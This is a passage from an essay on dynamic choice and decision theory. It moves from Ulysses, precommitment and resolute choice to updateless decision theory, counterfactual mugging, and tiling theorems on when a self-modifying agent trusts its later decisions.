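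She could even sink on the first day and still meet both conditions. If every option yields nothing from then on, she only has to lower her estimates to zero and let every more optimistic hypothesis fail its tests. Someone could prevent such a test only by removing the option of sinking beforehand, based on a judgement that no test has yet supported.

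## Choosing when the later self is not trusted

An agent who expects to choose badly later can remove an option in advance. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens without ending up on their island, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him if he tries to get free. He could instead have sailed past untied without considering how the song would affect him, or resolved to keep sailing and done so.

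### Three ways past the sirens

A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and plans around them, and she may restrict her later options in advance. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and keeps to it, even if she would choose differently if she considered the later choice afresh.

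In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek compares the three on a small decision tree. An agent can take B now, or wait and then choose between A and C. She now prefers A to B and B to C, but once only A and C remain, she will prefer C. For a Ulysses without ropes, A could be hearing the song and sailing home, B taking another route, and C landing on the sirens' island.

| Chooser | Plans | Gets | Condition she violates |
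|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A | C | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | B | B | Coincidence |
| Resolute | A | A | Separability |

The conditions come from Edward McClennen, who defends resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Dynamic consistency requires that a plan the agent accepts at the start remain acceptable while she carries it out. Coincidence requires that she reach the same outcome whether she chooses the whole plan at the start or one step at a time. Separability requires her to treat each later choice as a new problem with no history. An agent with stable preferences can satisfy all three, but the agent in Verbeek's tree must give one up.

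*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment on how people with inconsistent preferences over time behave. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated.

### What a binding device is worth to Ann

In Ann's second case, with the biased coin, the small bet is worth ⅓ of a dollar after the first toss. If ε is the chance that she will overconfidently make the large bet instead, watching that toss is worth ⅓ − 7ε/3 dollars, and not watching is worth 0.

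A naive Ann values watching at ⅓ whatever ε is, so she watches even if ε is 30% and, by her present credences, loses about 37 cents on average. A sophisticated Ann watches only if ε is below 1/7.

Suppose she can buy a device that, after the first toss, makes the small bet for her on whichever side came up. Watching is then worth ⅓ however likely she is to be overconfident. The device's value is the difference between this and the best she could do without it:

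⅓ − max(0, ⅓ − 7ε/3) = min(7ε/3, ⅓).

She should pay up to 7ε/3 dollars for the device while ε is at most 1/7, which is about 12 cents when ε is 5% and 23 cents when it is 10%. For any larger ε, the limit stays at a third of a dollar, because she can always avoid the danger by not watching.

A resolute Ann makes the small bet without a device and keeps the whole ⅓. But her resolve might fail. If it holds with probability r when she is overconfident, watching is worth

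⅓ − (7/3) × ε(1 − r).

With ε at 30%, she should watch if r is above about 52%. She needs to estimate how reliable her resolve is, as she had to estimate ε, but she doesn't need to be certain she will keep to it. If she simply assumes that r is 1, she is choosing naively again.

### The case for keeping to a plan

McClennen's argument for resolute choice is that it pays. In Verbeek's tree, the resolute agent gets A while the others get B or C, and she doesn't have to spend anything on ropes. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives an everyday case of someone who plans to watch one episode of a TV show during a coffee break and then wants to watch another. By her own standards, she seems to do better if she just stops. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier conclude that a rational agent follows whichever method of deliberation serves her concerns best,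 even when it requires an action that doesn't. (Updateless decision theory applies a similar idea to every choice.)

The main objection is that a plan gives the agent no new reason to act once circumstances favour breaking it. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), illustrates this. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. The money will arrive in the morning whether or not she later drinks the toxin, so by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink it. She knows this in advance, so it is hard to see how she could form the intention.

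Gauthier and McClennen hold that if the agent did well to adopt the plan, she should drink the toxin. Many philosophers find that absurd. Verbeek, developing an argument of David Velleman's, describes a further objection that the puzzle shows at most that an agent benefits from believing resoluteness is rational, and that this benefit is the wrong kind of reason to believe it.

However, the toxin puzzle is a poor guide to Ann's case. The intention to drink is useful only before it is time to drink, whereas the small bet is still better after the first toss, judged by Ann's earlier credences. If she becomes overconfident, she will still have the reason for her plan but will no longer recognize it.

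If an agent faces the same choice repeatedly, breaking a plan once can also harm it by giving it less reason to expect that it will keep later plans. The forum post *On Defecting On Yourself* describes the psychologist George Ainslie's example of a sober alcoholic who is tempted to have one last binge today and give up drinking tomorrow. If he binges today, he will have less reason to believe that he will stop tomorrow, because his later self will probably behave much as he does now. Similarly, if Ann starts out thinking every value of r equally likely and ε is 25%, she should watch at first, but a single lapse would lower her estimate of r enough to make her stop watching.

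### Intentions, resolutions and the earlier self

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, points out that Ulysses at the mast manages himself without governing himself, since the ropes prevent self-governance while the sirens sing. Bratman's account of planning is meant to explain how someone can rationally keep to a plan without being restrained. On this account, people need plans because they can't think everything through at the moment of action. Rationality therefore favours sticking to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and it requires a planner to consider how she will see the matter afterwards.

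Schwenkler's *How Temptation Works* discusses Bratman's example of a pianist who has dinner with a friend before each night's performance. The friend offers him good wine, which would spoil his playing. Every morning he prefers to refuse it, but every evening he is inclined to accept. Bratman's no-regret condition requires the planner to expect not to regret keeping to the plan, and to expect to regret breaking it. The pianist's plan to refuse the wine meets both requirements, while a plan to drink the toxin meets neither.

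The condition helps Ann less, because her large bet has a ⅔ chance of winning. If it wins, she will be a dollar better off than if she had kept to her plan, and may see nothing to regret.

Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, argues that a plan can pass Bratman's test and still be impossible to adopt. Suppose the person facing the toxin also has an important lecture to prepare, and reconsidering whether to drink would be worse for her than a day's illness. She would regret reconsidering and wouldn't regret following through. Hinchman argues that she still can't intend to drink, because she expects it to be reasonable not to reconsider but doesn't expect it to be reasonable to drink.

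Hinchman instead describes intention as mutual trust between a person's earlier and later selves. Someone who follows through on an intention without reconsidering it trusts the earlier self that formed it. When she formed it, she presumed that she was worthy of that trust, and she trusted her later self to reconsider only when reasonable. Hinchman adds in *Trust and Will* that a person can't trust an earlier self she judges untrustworthy, but she can trust one without having judged it trustworthy.

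On this account, Ann can reasonably keep to her small bet without first proving that her earlier self was right. But her earlier and later selves disagree about the coin, and a default in favour of trust doesn't settle which she should follow. Her evidence that people like her get overconfident could settle it, provided she still believes that evidence after the toss.

Richard Holton answers that she shouldn't reopen the question. He thinks temptation often works by corrupting judgement. Schwenkler recounts Holton's example of Homer, who resolves to go for a morning run and then, warm in bed, begins to doubt that he wants to be a runner at all. If Homer reconsidered, he might rationally decide to stay in bed, since that would fit his judgement at the time. A resolution protects him because it combines the intention to run with a second intention not to let anything deflect the first.

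*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the second intention is as vulnerable to temptation as the first. Schwenkler adds that a sensible resolution can't rule out reconsideration completely. Homer shouldn't run on an injured ankle, or at four in the morning before an early flight, and he can't list every exception in advance. So he has to judge from his bed whether today's excuse is good. He can also break his resolution without reconsidering it, by counting shorter and shorter jogs as runs.

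Another approach lets the agent reconsider but gives her earlier judgement some weight. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) compares a change of mind to a disagreement with another person. Suppose the first toss lands heads and Ann becomes 95% confident that the second will too. She remembers that her earlier self would have said ⅔. If she gives the two opinions equal weight, her confidence falls to about 81%. The large bet is better only if her confidence is above 90%, so she makes the small one. To prefer the large bet, she would have to give her later opinion more than 82% of the weight.

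This is the most convincing reply for cases like Ann's, because it gives her a reason she can recognise when she has to act. Her earlier opinion is evidence about the coin, and the plan matters only as a record of that opinion. The reply also implies, as the paper argues against Holton, that she should sometimes break her plan, because her later opinion may be the better one.

### When the earlier self knows less

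Binding protects an agent only if her earlier self is right about the mistakes she will make. If Ann thinks ε is 20% when it is really 1%, she will pay up to 33 cents for a device worth about 2 cents. She might also be wrong to regard her later confidence as a mistake. Let w be the probability that the large bet will win, given that she becomes confident enough to make it. The large bet is then worth 12w − 10 and the small one 2w − 1, so adding the device to watching changes her expected payoff by

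ε × (9 − 10w).

If w is ⅔, this is 7ε/3, as before. If w is above 0.9, this is negative, and she would do better without the device even if it were free. w could be that high if she becomes so confident only when she notices something decisive, such as a coin with heads on both sides.

Schwarz, in *Posts on: Decision Theory*, describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that executes the plan regardless of the information and goals it might otherwise have acted on. The plan must therefore include the right response to anything the agent might learn. Ann's device meets this requirement for the first toss because it responds to the side that comes up. A device that had to choose a side before the first toss would be worthless to her, since the small bet on heads is worth 0 at that point.

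Ulysses's plan was good partly because he didn't settle on it too soon. In Hammond's reading, the sorceress Circe enlarges Ulysses's decision tree stage by stage as she advises him. If he had committed to a plan before speaking to her, it probably wouldn't have included being tied to the mast.

Looser restrictions preserve more of the benefit of learning. It would be enough to stop Ann from making large bets, because an overconfident Ann would then choose the right small bet herself. A 60-cent fine on the large bet would restrict her even less. She would need to be more than 96% confident to prefer that bet, instead of 90%, which would deter her if she were only slightly overconfident, but not if she saw that the coin had two heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a similar scheme for people who keep putting off saving for retirement. It would make automatic deposits, charge a significant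 penalty for withdrawals, and require a month's notice from anyone who wants to leave.

### Mistaken beliefs and different preferences

Neth compares Ann to Odysseus, but Hammond notes that economists have usually treated Odysseus's story as one about changing tastes. Ann's two selves both want money and disagree only about the coin. The saver's two selves may agree on all the facts. Suppose she values any reward at its amount divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and can have either 6 on day 10 or 10 on day 12. On day 0 she values these at about 0.55 and 0.77, so she plans to wait for the 10. By day 10 she values them at 6 and about 3.3, so she takes the 6. She hasn't misjudged the size or timing of either reward.

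Ann could settle her disagreement with herself by consulting a record of her past choices. If her large bets win only two times in three, her later self is overconfident by a standard that both selves accept, and if she believed the record, she would want the device even after the toss. The saver could not learn from such a record that she is wrong to want the 6. Binding her to wait gains 4 if the rewards are not discounted, but loses about 2.7 by her valuation on day 10.

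Bratman's no-regret condition favours waiting if an agent's impatience is brief and she will later wish she had waited. It gives no such support if her preferences change permanently. If the sirens' song made Ulysses content to stay on the island forever, he would never regret landing there.

According to Verbeek, McClennen limits the case for resolute choice by counting an outcome as best only if the earlier and later selves can agree that it is. When the selves want different things, he looks for a fair bargain between them. Bratman objects that the earlier self will no longer be around when the later self acts, so it can't respond if the later self breaks the deal. Ulysses avoids this problem by having his crew enforce his earlier wishes with ropes, but the ropes would hold him even if he ought to give those wishes up.

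## When an agent would change its own later choices

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he couldn't change how the sirens' song would affect him. An agent that can rewrite its own program can control its later choices more directly, by settling them in advance or by replacing the rule its later self will use to make them. A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would not choose to replace it.

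Demski, writing with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport in March 2025, defines trust along the same lines. They divide an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to alter it, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if the earlier moments of an agent with those properties trust the later ones, so that the properties repeat over time as a tile repeats across a floor. (*Seeking Collaborators*, a description of the same project, treats tiling and reflective consistency as one problem.)

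This kind of trust depends on which changes the agent can make to its later choices. Suppose the agent outside the door thinks its later self has a 55% chance of picking the full box, and the only changes it can make are "always take the left box" and "always take the right box". Either would lower the value of the door from 5.5 to 5, so the agent trusts its later self, though it should still take the sure prize of 6. If it could also install a rule that never misreads the clue, it would do so, and would no longer trust its later self.

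### Wanting to be bound without expecting a mistake

Ann wanted a device to place her bets because she expected to misjudge the coin. An agent can also want to bind itself when it expects to make no mistake. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, gave the best-known example, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use a version with smaller stakes. Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this.

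Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10, or $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $10 and brings nothing in return, so an agent that conditionalises on heads will refuse. Before the toss, it should therefore be willing to spend up to $45 on a way to bind itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract under which the agent would lose more than $10 to a third party if it failed to pay.

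The later self in this story has the same values as the earlier one, updates correctly and picks the action that is best by its own credences. The source of the conflict shows up in the kind of table that served for the horse race, where each entry is the probability of a result times the payoff, in dollars:

| | Heads | Tails | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −5 | 50 | 45 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
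| Best in column | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Omega pays on tails only if the agent would pay on heads, so no agent can get the best entry in both columns. An agent that sees the coin before choosing therefore can't get the 50 in the bottom row, which is the value Good's theorem would give. The theorem's condition of act-state independence fails because the state of the world includes Omega's prediction. An updating agent gets 0 if it sees the coin first and 45 if it has to settle its answer beforehand, so the free observation is worth −$45.

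Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. If Omega predicts correctly with probability a, whether the agent would pay or refuse, then paying is worth 50a − 5 and refusing is worth 50(1 − a), so paying is better whenever a is above 0.55. Threats can have the same structure. A country may deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. But if its leaders would consider only the costs and benefits that remain after an attack, they would not follow through, and the threat would not deter an enemy who foresees this.

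### Choosing by the prior

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't need to bind itself in advance here, because UDT requires it to do, in each situation, what it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. A resolute chooser keeps to a plan she has adopted, but UDT requires the agent to pay even in Nesov's story, where it first hears of the game after the toss and so has no plan to keep.

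Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the first version, now known as UDT 1.0. When the agent observes o, it takes the available action a that maximises

E_p(u | π*(o) = a).

Here u is the agent's utility, p is its prior, and π* is its own policy, so "π*(o) = a" means "I do a when I observe o". The expectation uses the prior even though the agent has already observed o.

The agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the colour that comes up. The agent's answer after a red first ball matters only in cases where the first ball is red, and in those cases four of the nine remaining balls are red. The best answer by the prior is therefore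 4/9, the same as conditionalising would give. The two methods give different answers only when the agent's response to one observation affects what it gets in cases where it observes something else.

Some people dispute that paying Omega is rational. In the discussion under Nesov's post, one reader argues that someone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when the time comes, and another answers that the coin has already landed. Schwarz makes a similar objection to functional decision theory, which was developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and is closely related to UDT. In Schwarz's example, the agent can see a million dollars in a box, but under the theory this is irrelevant, and the agent should consider what the box would contain if the theory recommended something else. Schwarz adds that this requires supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't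 have, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to assign probabilities under that supposition.

Updateless choice also depends heavily on the prior. Another reader of Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who rewards exactly the people who would refuse Omega. If No-mega's reward is also $100, and p is the chance that the agent will meet No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth 45(1 − p) and one of refusing 100p. Refusing is better if p is above 9/29, or about 31%. An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once it has met Omega, but an updateless agent still chooses by its prior, so a badly chosen prior will go on affecting what it does.

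### Red and green buttons

Dai noticed in 2010 that UDT 1.0 has a problem because it chooses its response to one observation at a time. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport illustrate this with an agent that must press a red or a green button. An experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and has it choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

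Let g be the agent's credence that it presses green on its other turn. Pressing green now is worth 10g and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g), so green is better only if g is above ⅓. An agent that expects red on its other turn will press red, and if it has the same expectation on both turns, it will be right both times and get $5. Game theorists would call this an equilibrium, since neither press could do better if the other stayed the same. As a comment on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* notes, the best policy is always an equilibrium too, but an agent that adjusts one press at a time may never reach it. (If the agent couldn't tell the two turns apart, UDT 1.0 would press green, because a single choice would settle both.)

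Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy π at once, to maximise

E_p(u | π* = π).

The four policies for the two presses are worth 10, 5, 0 and 0, so the agent presses green both times. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that this calculation doesn't depend on any input. The agent works out the expected utility of every mapping from observations to actions, and then only has to look up its answer. This is Savage's single choice of policy again, and it is just as impractical for a bounded agent, because even two actions and a hundred possible observations give more than 10³⁰ policies.

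An agent that uses UDT 1.0 and expects to press red would rewrite itself if it could, because pressing green now and forcing its second press to be green would earn it $10 instead of $5. UDT 1.0 is therefore not reflectively consistent in every problem, and any proof that it is reflectively consistent must exclude cases like this one.

### A theorem without a later decision

The 2025 paper defines a self-modifying action as one that fixes what the agent will do after certain observations. Each such action has a twin that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. To remove self-modification from a policy, one replaces each self-modifying action with its twin and writes the forced later actions directly into the policy. The resulting "effective policy" produces the same behaviour without self-modification.

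A tiling theorem must also assume that the world is fair. Otherwise, agents could get less utility just for keeping their decision rule, which would give them a reason to change it. In a fair problem, an agent may get less utility for walking east, because it could walk another way, but not for being written in C++. The first theorem uses a version called Policy Fairness, which states that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

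Given Policy Fairness, the first theorem states that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Take any policy that involves self-modification. Its effective policy produces the same behaviour, so by fairness it has the same expected utility, and it involves no self-modification. So no self-modifying policy can beat all the others. (The agent may still be indifferent, which would leave it free to rewrite itself for no reason.)

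This result proves very little about trust, because UDT 1.1 makes one decision before anything happens, so the agent never has to rely on a choice it has yet to make. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport therefore find the result unsatisfying. They want a theorem that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which requires tiling results to allow for Vingean reflection.

### Assuming that one's choices fit together

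The second theorem covers UDT 1.0, which considers each choice separately and can be uncertain about the others. The theorem keeps Policy Fairness and adds Policy Coordination. Under Policy Coordination, if some policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's own policy π*, then after every observation the agent rates π's action at least as highly as its own. In the button game, an agent that expects to press red on its other turn violates this assumption, because it rates a single green press below a red one even though pressing green twice is the better policy.

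Suppose that after some observation o, UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. The proof derives a contradiction in three steps:

1. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is worth as much as its actual policy.
2. By Policy Coordination, the agent must rate the action that the effective policy recommends at o at least as highly as the self-modifying action it actually takes.
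3. But the effective policy recommends an ordinary action, and the agent was supposed to rate every ordinary action lower.

The agent now makes separate decisions, but its trust in them is almost entirely assumed. Demski and his co-authors say that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, not because of anything about how it decides. Wyeth made much the same complaint about the condition that keeps Self-AIXI from avoiding good options.

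### Knowing the rule but not the action

In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. Suppose it now observes o and could take a self-modifying action m, which forces it to do b after a later observation o′. Write V(m) for the prior expected utility of doing m at o, and V(a, b) for that of doing a at o and b at o′. The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces isn't itself a self-modification.
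- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Doing m is worth the same as doing its harmless twin, m̂, given that the agent will do b at o′ anyway. In symbols, V(m) = V(m̂, b).
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that after any observation, it will take whichever action UDT 1.0 ranks highest there. It needn't know which action that is.
- **Action Coordination.** Consider the pair of actions, one for each observation, with the highest value V, where the first must be an ordinary action. The agent is certain that the action UDT 1.0 ranks highest at o′ is the second member of this pair.
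- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Let β stand for the description "whichever action is the second member of the best pair". If the agent supposes that it will do β at o′, and combines this with the best ordinary action at o, the result is worth at least as much to it as the best pair.

("Argmax" is the mathematical term for whatever makes a quantity as large as possible.) With these assumptions, the proof is a short chain of comparisons:

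1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, V(m) = V(m̂, b).
2. The actions m̂ and b are one possible pair, so V(m) is at most the value of the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the value of the best pair is at most the highest value of V(a, β) for any ordinary action a.
4. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure and Action Coordination, the agent is already certain that it will do β at o′. Supposing something it is certain of makes no difference, so V(a, β) = V(a).
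5. Therefore V(m) is at most the highest value of V(a) for any ordinary action a, and the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself.

(Step 4 also needs the agent to give each ordinary action some positive probability, since otherwise it has no well-defined expectations conditional on taking it.)

Although this agent may be unable to predict its later choice, it knows that its later self will follow a certain rule, and it concludes that forcing a particular action can't improve on that rule. The Löbian obstacle prevents agents that act only on proofs from reaching such a conclusion, but it doesn't arise here because this agent works with expected utilities.

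The theorem's assumption about coordination is also weaker than in an earlier version, given in an appendix, which required that learning one of the agent's actions never change which action is best elsewhere. The button game always violates that condition, because an agent that learned it had pressed red on one turn should press red on the other. In the newer version, it is enough that UDT 1.0 ranks pressing green highest by itself, which it does if g is above ⅓.

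Knowledge of Decision Procedure is harder to accept. It requires the agent to be certain that it will follow its rule, and Neth's argument against being certain that one will conditionalise applies here too. If the agent thinks it might lapse, it may slightly prefer forcing the right action in advance to leaving itself free to choose. Demski has since worked on this problem, and his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. The 2025 paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work.

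The limit on self-modifications is also severe. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport expect that later theorems can relax it but not remove it for agents that learn. A permanent change to the agent has endless consequences, so the agent can never observe all of them and learn whether the change was good.

### How much faith the proof needs

Most of the trust comes in at step 3, through an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. An agent can suppose something about its later choice by naming an action, as in "I take the left box", or by only describing it, as in "I take whichever box belongs to the best plan". If the left box belongs to the best plan, both suppositions are about the same choice, but an agent that hasn't worked this out may value them differently. The assumption requires the agent to value the supposition that describes the action at least as much as the one that names it.

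To satisfy the assumption that the best action is the best, the agent must either know how much that action is worth or overestimate it, so the assumption is not the truism it may look like. Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. They admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, since the agent needn't know its later action but must value it as accurately as if it did.

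Suppose a chess player knows from experience that in half of positions like this one, the best move she can find gives her a 70% chance of winning, and in the other half it gives her a 50% chance. Before she analyses the position, a sensible estimate is 60%. But if this is one of the better positions, the assumption required her to expect at least 70% from the start, so her estimate was too low. Without doing the analysis, she can be sure of satisfying the assumption only by expecting 70% every time, which would be too optimistic on average.

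The two-box example shows how demanding Faith in Joint Argmax is. Suppose the agent's prior implies that the left box is full, but the agent hasn't yet worked this out. The best plan, going in and taking the left box, is worth 10. If q is the agent's credence that its rule will select the full box, then going in and following the rule is worth 10q. Faith in Joint Argmax requires 10q to be at least 10, so q must be 1. An agent that thought its later judgement 95% reliable would fail this condition, even though it would have good reason to go in rather than take the sure prize.

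In the button game, the same assumption requires the agent to be certain that it will press green on its other turn. Pressing green now is worth 10g, and the best pair is worth 10, so g must be 1. An agent that can't foresee its later action fits the theorem only where several actions might turn out to have the same high value, as the two boxes do.

An agent also violates the assumption if it lowers its estimate of its highest-rated plan to allow for the optimizer's curse, because the assumption requires it to expect the plan to be worth at least its full rating. Correcting every estimate would remove the bias, but the agent would still have to know the highest corrected value before calculating it.

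An overconfident agent, on the other hand, easily satisfies the assumption. A player who believed she would find a winning move in every position would never want to commit to a move in advance, however badly she played. The theorem shows that an agent with enough faith in its rule has no motive to abandon it, but that faith may be undeserved, and an agent could satisfy every assumption and still get poor results.

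Small failures of faith do only limited harm, however. If supposing β is worth at most η less to the agent than the best pair, the rest of the proof still holds with an error of at most η, so no self-modification can look more than η better than making no change. The agent will then keep its rule if rewriting itself carries a penalty greater than η. A logical inductor's distrust of its later estimates shrinks towards zero, which makes a small η plausible in the long run, but its guarantees don't give the size of η on any particular day.

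Several of the assumptions also raise a technical difficulty: they put one expectation inside another, so the agent's credences must cover facts about those same credences. Christiano's system of self-referential probabilities could make sense of this, but no computer could run it.

### Agents that learn by thinking

In the theorems, the agent uses the same prior p for every decision. Suppose that a distant digit of π determines which box is full, and that p gives each box a ½ probability of being full. Under p, each box has an expected value of 5, even after the later self has calculated the digit. An agent that always chose by p would gain nothing from the calculation unless the result counted as an observation. UDT therefore needs an account of what an agent observes when it thinks.

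Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call uncertainty about the results of one's own computations computational uncertainty, and they take logical induction as their starting point. This creates a problem, because an agent that did whatever its earliest self would have wanted to commit to would be acting on a logical inductor's early probabilities, which are nearly arbitrary. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* similarly notes that UDT, in some senses, doesn't learn, and describes attempts to let an agent revise some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence.

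The 2025 paper uses a second version of counterfactual mugging to show when an updateless agent should act as though it had updated. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. Suppose that when the real toss lands tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice tosses. If h is the probability of heads given the practice tosses, the expected value of paying is 100(1 − h) − 10h, which is positive when h is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses, h is 9/10 by Laplace's rule, so the agent should pay. After ten heads in ten tosses, h is 11/12, so it should refuse.

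Suppose instead that Omega pays $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Agreeing to pay after any one series of tosses then raises Omega's payment whenever the coin lands tails, even if the practice tosses went differently. Per unit of the series' probability, agreeing gains $50 and costs $10h, so the agent should pay even if it has seen only heads. In both versions, the agent should take the practice tosses into account exactly when Omega does.

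For a set of observations o of which exactly one will occur, and a supposition φ about the agent's response to one of them, the prior expected utility divides into branches:

E_p(u | φ) = Σ_o p(o | φ) · E_p(u | φ, o).

If φ makes almost no difference to the probabilities of the branches or to the value of the other branches, the agent can ignore those branches and will act as though it had updated. This happens with the urn but not in the original mugging, where a policy of paying on heads raises the value of the tails branch from 0 to 100. Demski and his co-authors would like agents to treat their own calculations in the same way, so that a foolish early opinion does no harm once the agent has thought further, unless there is some advantage in sticking to it. They don't yet know which conditions on the agent's early beliefs would ensure this.

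### Turning thoughts into observations

They propose that a thinking agent observes its own complete state of belief. A policy then assigns an action to each list of credences the agent might come to have. But on any day a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all of those prices would be far longer than any sentence it has priced. The inductor therefore has no usable credences about what its complete state of belief will be tomorrow, and UDT needs those credences to compare policies.

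Sam Eisenstat suggested a way round this in unpublished work, which the paper describes under the name Bayesian logical induction. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices obey the basic rules of probability each day, so that, for example, a sentence and its negation have prices that add up to 1. It divides sentences into small ones, which the market actually prices, and large ones, which nobody trades. Changing the prices of large sentences doesn't affect whether the system is a logical inductor, so one can choose them to suit. Eisenstat's construction does so as follows:

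1. Small sentences keep their market prices, rounded so that only finitely many complete price lists are possible each day.
2. Given that the price list on some later day will be Q, today's credence in any sentence is the price that Q gives it. If the agent supposes the lists for two later days, the later list decides.
3. Today's credences about tomorrow's list make today's price for each sentence equal to the average of its possible prices tomorrow.

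Suppose a sentence costs 50 cents today, and tomorrow's list will price it at either 80 or 20 cents, with equal probability. The average is 50 cents, as the third rule requires. If tomorrow's price is 80 cents, the agent's new credence is the one it already had conditional on that list. An hour's thought is then an ordinary case of conditionalising, with the new list of prices as the evidence.

The second rule is van Fraassen's Reflection applied to whole states of belief. The construction imposes it by definition, without the blur that logical induction needs for sentences about their own later prices. For example, a sentence might state that its own price tomorrow will be below 50 cents. The second rule gives it a credence of 60% on the supposition that tomorrow's list prices it at 60 cents, even though that price would make it false. The basic rules of probability allow this, because seeing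 that the list and the sentence conflict takes some further reasoning.

Demski and his co-authors find another gap, which is that the construction lets an agent be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. The agent's average forecast of tomorrow's prices then automatically matches today's, but whenever a price changes, the agent has to update on an event it had given probability zero. Its beliefs about the small sentences would probably not imply this certainty, so its large and small beliefs would still be inconsistent.

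They propose two further constraints to tie large beliefs to small ones. One is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus that of B. The other, which Martín Soto suggested, is that an agent confident that everything has some property should be at least as confident that any particular thing has it, even when the sentence about that thing is large. This would help an agent apply what it knows about the consequences of its actions to sentences of the form "in this state of belief, I do a", which UDT 1.0 needs in order to choose.

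The paper conjectures that some combination of these conditions will support both a version of UDT 1.0 for agents with computational uncertainty and a tiling theorem for that version. Demski and Soto earlier produced one version of UDT for such agents, but it did not lead to a tiling theorem, and Demski and his co-authors now consider it not very good. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction, which Demski hopes to improve.
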